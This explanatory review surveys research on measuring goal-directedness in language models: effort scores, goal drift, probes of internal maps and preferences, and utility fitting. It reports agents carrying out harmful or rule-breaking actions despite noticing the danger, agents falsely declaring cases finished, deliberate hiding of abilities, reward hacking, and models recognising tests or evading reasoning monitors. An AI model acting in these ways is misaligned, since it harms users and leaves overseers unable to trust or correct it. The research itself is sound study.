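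The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and subtask for three, four and five blocks. A perfect choice of two blocks beats a random one by an average of only 2.5 cm with five blocks and 1.25 cm with three, so small errors in the estimate of full ability can noticeably change the score. With three blocks, an average tower of 16 cm scores 0.8 if full ability would give 16.25 cm, but 0.91 if it would give 16.1 cm.

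### Measuring too little

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but did not.

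GD depended on how well a model did relative to its ability, not on success alone. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD because they built about as well in the full task as in the separate test of building. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had lower GD because they were nearly perfect in the separate test but no better than the others in the full task.

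Models often perform worse as their context grows, which could have explained the shortfall. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so context length was not the main cause, except perhaps for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. The ranking also broadly matched two simpler measures: how many times a model measured a single block and how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues see this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The evidence is limited, though, because all the tasks involve blocks and the Combined task reuses the skills from the other three. The researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They also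 excluded runs that a model had not finished after about 100 steps. Most of these runs came from smaller models, and excluding them may have made those models look more goal-directed than they are, since repeating steps without making progress can be a failure to pursue the goal.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers improved when the researchers told it to "really go for it" on Information Gathering, and got worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. They report that the encouraged model was still far from using its full ability, though they also say its original shortfall on this task was too small to be certain of.

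*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested more prompts on five older models. Telling a model that a task was pointless or too difficult reliably reduced its effort and performance, as judged by another language model. Encouraging prompts, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. The models also rated their own motivation for each task from 0 to 100, and these ratings correlated with judged effort (0.31 to 0.44). But the ratings were also higher for tasks the models said they had mastered, so part of the correlation may come from ability.

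### Do newer models stop early?

Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models but left them out because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. There seems to be no published rerun on models from 2026. This is a large gap, since reasoning can change how much information a model gathers. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 answered 24% of the tasks in one set of data problems without looking anything up. At high reasoning effort, that fell to 3%, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 70%. But more reasoning made little difference to how often GPT-5.5 answered without looking anything up.

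Newer models also often stop long tasks early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that 65.6% of runs on the AutoLab benchmark ended because the agent stopped, typically after using about a third of its budget. Some models normally used the whole budget, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after about a fifth. Agents tended to stop just after handing in work, whether or not they were still making progress.

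*SkillHorizon* (2026) varied the length of the tasks. When tasks were about 16 times longer, Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate fell from 78.6% to 8.1%, and the share of its allowance that it typically left unused in failed runs rose from 18% to 96%. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped one task with 11 of 81 pages done, after using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. Its results on the same tasks changed substantially when the software around it changed, so its tendency to stop early may not come from the model alone.

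None of these projects calculated GD, and an agent may stop because it doesn't know how to continue. *BABA-Bench* (2026), for example, tests agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. In 71% of the incomplete runs, the agent declared the case finished while required work remained, but the main reason for incomplete cases was that agents didn't find the route to a solution. They might have found it if they had tried longer, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to effort.

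*Push Your Agent* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by asking an agent for a stated quantity of work and checking externally whether the agent delivered it. If an agent correctly completes 40 of 100 similar items and then stops, a lack of skill is a less likely explanation. Even the stronger agents in the study had difficulty reaching high counts.

### Effort or performance?

Everitt and colleagues object that earlier measures, including MEG, do not separate goal-directedness from ability. MEG, which Everitt helped develop, does allow for unskilled agents, but they still get lower scores.

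Suppose two mice must choose between left and right to find some cheese. One has a blocked nose and finds the cheese 60% of the time, which is the best it can do. The other could find it every time but finds it only 80% of the time.

| Mouse | Success | MEG (nats) | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked nose, full use of ability | 60% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Good nose, partial use of ability | 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 |

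The two scores rank the mice in opposite orders. The first mouse makes full use of its ability, but its behaviour is hard to tell from random choice and so provides little evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The objection is therefore right about MEG as a measure of effort, but MEG's developers intended it to measure evidence.

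Unlike MEG, GD requires an estimate of ability. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that GD could in theory correct for limited abilities. They give the example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move. The stone's actual performance is the same as its performance by chance and its performance at full ability, so GD is zero divided by zero. GD is undefined for any system that can't affect the outcome, and unreliable for one that barely can.

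For some purposes, performance matters more than effort. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) treated goal-directedness as a combination of intention and competence in their interim report, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*. They considered competence more relevant to safety, because an agent that can't achieve its goals is less dangerous. A commenter said the tests looked like general capability tests and asked what they added to existing benchmarks. The researchers answered that they planned to break goal-directedness into separate abilities, such as planning and coherence.

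The danger from a model today depends on what it achieves, which an ordinary capability test measures. GD adds information about how that might change. A model with a low GD has abilities it isn't using, and a better prompt, different software or more training might bring them out, whereas a model with a GD of 1 can improve only by becoming more capable.

### Other reasons for a low or high GD

A model may have every skill a task needs but be unable to combine them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that agents which get most individual tool calls right often fail the whole task. GD would count this inability as a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read their models' transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.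 Ruling out an inability to combine skills would be much harder for a month-long software project, where nobody can list all the necessary skills in advance.

GD also relies on a model trying harder on a subtask than on the whole task. The model that built a 17 cm tower could have built one of 18 cm. If it had also been careless in the measuring test, the tester might have estimated its full ability at 17.2 cm, and its GD would have been 0.91 instead of 0.67. A model that was equally careless in both, or that deliberately hid its abilities in both, would score 1. This makes GD a poor test for a model that has a reason to hide its abilities.

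Training can also give a model goals that interfere with the one in the prompt, such as keeping answers short or finishing quickly. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a bias of this kind explains some apparent laziness. When a model has to pick the taller of a 9 cm and an 8 cm block, measuring each four times instead of once adds about 1.5 mm to the average result, or a quarter of a millimetre for each of the six extra measurements. A model trained to save steps might reasonably stop after the first two. A low GD score would correctly indicate that the model hadn't fully pursued the goal in the prompt, but it wouldn't show that the model had no goal.

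### Following an instruction too far

Pursuing the stated goal as hard as possible is sometimes the wrong thing to do. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied what they call blind goal-directedness in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer through its mouse and keyboard. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 of each of three kinds:

- The context makes a harmless instruction harmful. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
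- The instruction is ambiguous. The user asks the agent to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts and one of them deletes everything.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible. The user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, or to reserve 20,000 GB on a disk of 54 GB.

The researchers ran nine models for up to 15 steps per task. Another language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent intended to do the undesirable thing and whether it fully carried it out.

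| Model | Undesirable intention | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The two columns separate intention from ability in a different way from GD. Llama-3.2-11B did the least damage of these models, but only because it usually failed at what it set out to do. In a sample of 48 GPT-4.1 runs, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.75% of the verdicts. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

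Prompts that told the agents to consider the context or pause before each step reduced the rate of undesirable intentions, at best from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Some agents recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. One wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the insecure command.

Whether this is too much goal-directedness depends on what the tester takes the goal to be. If the goal is to change the files' permissions, the agent achieved it completely, so GD would be high. But if the goal is to protect the files, the agent did worse than if it had done nothing, so GD could be negative. "Blind instruction-following" might therefore be a better name for this example.

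The problem continued in later models. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks with harmless instructions, such as logging in to a website that turns out to be a copy made to steal passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks, and most other agents did so on more than 90%. If every run had the same independent chance of harm, 73.0% would correspond to about 35% per run. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked in a team of agents, its rate rose from 73.0% to 92.7%, apparently because each agent saw only a part of the task that looked innocent.

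Training agents to finish what they start may make them less safe even as it improves their scores on tests of effort. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents long tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Greater persistence raised the rate of violations across four models from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user said nothing, agreed with everything or expressed trust in the agent. It returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked the agent to explain each action before allowing the next.

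A tester can check for both failures by pairing tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used 263 pairs. The agent should act in one version of each task and hold back in the other, and a pair counted only if the agent got both right. An agent that always acted or always refused would therefore score zero. The 17 models scored between 33.0% and 59.5%, and skill at solving tasks did not predict good judgement about when to hold back.

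### Keeping a goal over a long run

An agent may also start with the right goal and gradually abandon it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever sets up the agent) gave the goal, either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then came under pressure to pursue the other goal, through emails from the fund's stakeholders and news articles, but was never directly told to switch.

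Like GD, their drift score compares an agent with itself. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Given a simple statement of the goal, four models from 2024 had drift scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimize emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximize profits. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

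Some of this drift may have been reasonable, since a human fund manager might also consider stakeholders' views unless told not to. Pressure was most effective when the messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value. Under the simple profit instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller models from the same companies, so the scores measure more than a lack of ability.

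In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, but it sometimes failed to sell those it already held. The other models drifted more when the first phase had lasted longer.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the first phase. Replacing it with one repeated token, at the same text length, mostly reduced drift substantially. Replacing the agent's own messages with random strings increased drift in the models that had drifted most before. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and not just losing track of an instruction far back in the text, but most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

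In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

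Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini left old investments in place until the researchers specified in the prompt that the goal applied to them too. Other failures are harder to explain this way. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt halfway through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal if its reasoning mode was off, but usually switched to the new one if it was on.

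Menon and colleagues also tested which goal the models followed when the system prompt and the user contradicted each other. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than most of the other models, yet it was among those that drifted from their goal after taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini. How closely a model follows its instructions in a new conversation is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when it takes over another agent's unfinished work.

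## Tests that compare behaviour with internal representations

A model that moves away from its goal may not be pursuing that goal, or may be mistaken about where the goal is. If testers could read from the model's activations where it believes the goal is, they could distinguish these cases by checking whether the move would be a good one if that belief were correct. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal, Fade Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

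### Three hundred grids

The model received each grid as rows of symbols, with one token per square. Its instructions were to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and to answer with up, down, left or right. After each answer, the software updated the grid and prompted the model again. The researchers chose this task because it is an MDP with a known optimal policy.

They used five grid sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six wall densities, from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops). They generated ten random grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They set the model's reasoning effort to "low" because it could not finish reasoning about large or dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

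The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, and they made no significant difference to the results. This does not rule out a habit of moving in a particular direction. If the original grids had no preferred direction, a model that tended to go right would do better on about as many reflected grids as it did worse on, and the average would not change.

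In another set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys open doors.

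A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the key was present and 75.5% when it was absent, but with about 100 pairs of runs, a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

### Decoding a map

The researchers recorded the model's activations at three formatting tokens just before it began to reason, and again just before it answered. They trained a probe that takes these activations and the coordinates of one square, and classifies the square as agent, goal, wall, empty or, for smaller grids, outside the grid. Applying the probe to every square produces a complete map, which they call a cognitive map.

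A probe built as a small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly before the model reasoned, and 75.7% on the 11×11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% on those grids. The maps nearly always marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked several nearby squares and missed many walls. Even on the largest grids, the most likely square for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the correct one.

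Part of this blur may come from how the probe was trained. A 15×15 grid has 225 squares but only one goal, so the researchers repeated the rarer kinds of square in the training data until all kinds were equally common. As a result, the probe does not account for how rare goals are. If the activations are twice as likely at a goal as at an open square, the probe gives two-to-one odds for a goal, even if the grid has a hundred open squares and only one goal.

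The model can also look back at the exact grid in its prompt while it reasons, so it does not need to store a precise map at the three tokens the researchers examined. The accuracy of the decoded maps fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the model's activations had shifted from representing the grid to supporting the choice of the next move.

### Wrong moves that fit the decoded map

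For each move, Arghal and colleagues put the agent and the goal on their most likely squares in the decoded map and worked out the best moves there. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

| Wall density | Moves right on the true grid | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
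|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 37.4% |

The share was lowest in the mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. Some of the matches must be coincidences. On an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal unless the goal is in the same row or column as the agent, so if a map placed the goal on a random square, any given move would look optimal about half the time. In a maze, the figure might be between a quarter and a half. The researchers report no comparison with random or deliberately wrong maps, so the results for dense grids are hard to interpret. The results for sparse walls are harder to attribute to chance, although they are based on fewer mistakes.

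The researchers also calculated the reverse, which is how often a move that was wrong on the decoded map was right on the true grid. This was 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. Combining the two rates shows how all the moves divide up:

| Move is optimal on | 7×7 grids | 15×15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both the true grid and the decoded map | 89% | 66% |
| Only the true grid | 9% | 13% |
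| Only the decoded map | 1% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% |

Across all grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were right on the decoded maps and 86.9% were right on the true grids. If the decoded maps faithfully copied the model's beliefs, its moves should fit them at least as well as they fit the true grids. The model therefore had better information about the grid than the probe recovered. In principle, the method can distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal, but it needs a more accurate probe before anyone can rely on its result for a single move.

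The researchers partly allowed for this by considering three, five or ten likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one. The decoded maps then accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. But this improvement was to be expected, because as the number of candidate positions grows, almost any move becomes optimal for at least one of them.

### Decoding a plan

The researchers used a second kind of probe to predict the model's next ten moves from the same activations. It predicted all ten at once, because a probe given its own earlier predictions could extend the path without using the activations, for example by predicting "right" after two earlier predictions of "right". They scored the probe on how often its first *N* predictions were all correct.

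The best probe overall predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The activations from after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but those from before reasoning were better for longer ones. With these earlier activations, the probe got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time and the first seven 3.8%. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1% of the time.

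Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat because a path to a goal often continues in the same direction. A better baseline would take the first move and predict that every later move repeats it. These sequences also may not be plans. The model received a new grid before every move and reasoned from scratch, so it never had to decide on a second move while choosing the first. A probe could predict several later moves just from the rough positions of the agent and the goal.

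The 66.5% also shows how much a probe can miss. After reasoning, the model can usually read its chosen move from the text it has just written, so it doesn't need to store the move at the three tokens studied.

### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. In a method called activation patching, they ran the model on one grid, replaced some of its activations with those from the other, and checked whether it switched to the other grid's move.

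Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether the researchers patched the grid text or the tokens just before the reasoning or the answer. Patching all layers at once did change the move when they patched the grid text or the token just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid amounts to showing the model a different grid, so this result is little evidence of where the model stores its map. The researchers think the information is spread across layers. The evidence that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves remains correlational until someone changes that map and sees the move change with it.

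Even a successful intervention would not show where the goal came from. The prompt named the goal and marked it with a G, so these probes look for beliefs about a known goal. Finding a goal that the tester doesn't know about is harder. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that any such probe depends on what the tester takes an internal state to mean, an objection they make to mechanistic measures in general.

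### MEG over hidden states

MEG can miss a goal that is not among the tester's chosen targets. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues hoped to address this by computing MEG for utility functions that take the network's hidden states (its activations) as input. The search could then find a goal without the tester having to name it. Nobody seems to have published such a calculation yet.

Hidden states from just before an answer partly encode the answer, so a flexible utility function based on them could reward whatever the model was about to do. Every deterministic policy would then get the maximum score, as it does when the targets are the model's own words. A tester could avoid this by using only hidden states from after a move, when the model reads the new grid.

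The grid world would be a convenient place to try this, because a 7×7 grid has few enough positions to record the activations for each one. A natural candidate for the utility is the model's internal estimate of how close it is to the goal. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to estimate this distance, and the probes' average error was about three steps. One move changes the distance by at most one step, so errors of that size could hide the effect of a move unless they were similar on neighbouring squares.

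### Representations of value and preference

Other researchers have looked for internal signals of how good an outcome is. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer a problem correctly. The probes needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. The researchers called these "value neurons". Other neurons, which they named after dopamine, tracked changes in the chance of success from one paragraph of reasoning to the next.

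Xu and colleagues then set 1% of the neurons in one layer to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. Accuracy fell to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer, when they chose value neurons, but stayed close to 75% when they chose neurons at random. Removing the value neurons from one layer hardly affected the recall of facts. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and removing those might harm performance for other reasons.

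"Value" here means the expected chance of a correct answer. A model could have a neuron that tracks this chance without having the goal of answering correctly, just as a student can know that they will probably pass an exam without caring whether they do.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring goals by studying choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, they repeatedly offered two models pairs of tasks and let them choose which to do. They turned the choices into a preference score for each task and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from each model's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

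The probe defines a direction in activation space that the researchers call a preference vector. In Gemma, they added this vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, at a single layer and with a strength of 6% of the typical activation. Gemma then chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time, and a random direction of the same strength had no effect. The grid-world study could not obtain this kind of causal evidence.

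The vector's scores depend on the character Gemma is playing, so the vector does not represent any particular goal. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones by default, but this reversed when the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The scores from a probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the text did not reverse, which suggests that the vector reflects more than the wording of the conversation. Gilg and colleagues point out that this dependence on character is a problem for safety monitors, because the same internal signal can accompany good or bad behaviour.

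The vector also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent approval in a broad sense that includes preferring a task. Choosing between two tasks is also a single decision, so a model could strongly and consistently prefer poetry to spreadsheets without ever planning ahead to get more poetry.

### Reading goals in frontier models

The largest interpretability teams no longer expect to read goals from a complete account of how a network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

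Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so testers of behaviour who rely on a model's words to learn what it was trying to do will miss more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

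Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study, neuron by neuron, how a network chooses its actions, but understanding each neuron would still not show which combination of them amounts to a goal.

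Some tools turn activations directly into words. The "J-lens" lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is accurate.

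Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters for any behavioural measure, because a model that recognises a test may pursue its goals differently outside it. The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the auditors checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

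Probes can also look for particular kinds of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task intended, while the visible text still looks harmless. Some probes separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that they succeed because a lying model represents one thing as true and outputs another. A model that represented its harmful goal as right would have no such conflict to detect. When Gemma played a character that preferred harmful tasks, its preference vector scored them above harmless ones, which suggests how a model could come to represent a harmful goal as right.

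## Evidence about goals that nobody wrote in the prompt

Gemma's preference vector came from the tasks it chose when nobody had told it what to prefer. A tester can also look for a pattern in such choices without reading activations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. The researchers labelled the two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

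### Fitting a utility function to choices

The researchers then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one question to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a parrot has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot 84% of the time.

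A reward function over everything a model writes can fit any behaviour, but this utility function can fail to fit the model's choices. It has only 1,000 parameters to account for the 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 outcomes. The researchers also tested it on comparisons they had left out of the fitting.

Its accuracy rose steadily with the models' capability, as measured by a general-knowledge test, and contradictions became rarer. If coin tosses decided the preferences among three outcomes, a quarter of the results would be cycles, like the pizza preferences in Yudkowsky's example. For the largest models, fewer than 1% were cycles. More capable models also assigned a gamble a value closer to the average value of its possible results.

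The researchers wrote 20 short stories to test whether models value situations as means to ends. In each story, two starting situations could each lead to either of two final ones. Suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting 20% of the time. If the promotion is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, hard work should be worth 0.7 and coasting 0.2. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the pattern did not arise automatically.

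Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. The evidence for an orderly ranking is good, but the ranking might reflect knowledge of what people generally value. Different models' utilities became more alike as capability rose, and the researchers suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The ranking also depends on the character a model plays. When a model answered as American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump at 0.13. To treat the default ranking as the model's own goal, a tester has to assume that the default character is not just another role the model plays.

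### Wording, order and action

Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer, so the researchers repeated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, so the overall ranking does not depend much on wording. The evidence is weaker for close comparisons, because similar outcomes could change places and the correlation would still be high when the list includes outcomes as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

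The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it chose whichever was labelled A. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model expresses indifference by always choosing A when it has to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, which improved the fit for many models. A small fixed bias towards A would produce the same results, since it would decide close cases but not override strong preferences. On either explanation, GPT-4o barely distinguishes $3,000 from a car, so the order effect has little impact on the ranking.

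Claims about the strength of preferences are less secure. The researchers report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this by fitting a curve U(N) = *a* ln N + *b* to the utility of *N* lives in each country. If two countries have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth exp((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. If *b* is 0.46 higher for the first country, this exchange rate is 1.6 when *a* = 1 but ten when *a* = 0.2. A model whose utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives will therefore seem to have extreme exchange rates, even if it favours one country only slightly.

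The remaining objection is that a stated choice may not predict an action. In one test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that one kind of statement predicts another, but the test didn't involve any actions. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their preferences had changed, though the paper notes that this doesn't show that they would resist such a change. The models in the study all date from 2024 or earlier.

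### Working backwards from a model's outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a model's ordinary outputs, without asking the model questions. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested the method on models whose training reward they knew. They trained two small Pythia models to write less toxic text, using their own reward model. They then trained a second reward model to score non-toxic text of the kind the trained model would write above toxic text from the original model. This second reward model was a single linear layer on top of the original model's activations.

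The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, which is chance. The researchers also trained new models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller size, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger size, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%, but the original reward did no better.

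These results are weaker evidence about hidden goals than the accuracy suggests. The researchers built the comparison around toxicity, so the method did not have to discover which difference mattered. At the end of training, the recovered rewards classified toxic text slightly more accurately than the original reward did, so they can't have been faithful copies of it. Accuracy at spotting toxicity therefore does not measure how well the method recovered the reward that shaped the model.

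Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a version of the reward after each of 60 rounds of training for the smaller model. Eight versions performed about equally well but gave different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. The training data can't be used to choose between them because they contain only comparisons of the two kinds of sentence. For example, one reward might give 11 to a polite sentence and 1 to a toxic one, while another gives 7 and −19. If silence earns 0, the toxic sentence scores higher than silence under the first reward and lower under the second.

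The researchers see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits a new model. That is reasonable for training, but an auditor who wants to know what the existing model would do in a new situation still has eight possible answers.

*IR³* (2026) does without the division into toxic and non-toxic text. It mixes one answer from a tuned model with several from a baseline model and trains a reward *R* to pick out the tuned model's answer. The method assumes that tuning multiplied the probability of each answer by exp(*R*/β), apart from a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when all the answers respond to the same prompt, which leaves

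P(answer *i* is from the tuned model) = exp(R_i/β) / Σ exp(R_j/β),

where the sum runs over all the answers in the mixture. With one answer from each model and a reward difference of β ln 4, the odds should be four to one.

The ideal solution is the log-ratio reward, which exists for any two such models whether or not either has a goal. It describes what tuning changed, so a goal that both models share does not appear in it. *IR³* also acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same policy.

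### Giving a model opposite beliefs

A tester can separate some of these explanations by changing what a model believes its actions will achieve. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ask whether a model tries to satisfy its grader or the people it is supposed to serve. The grader normally rewards what developers want, so both kinds of model behave alike.

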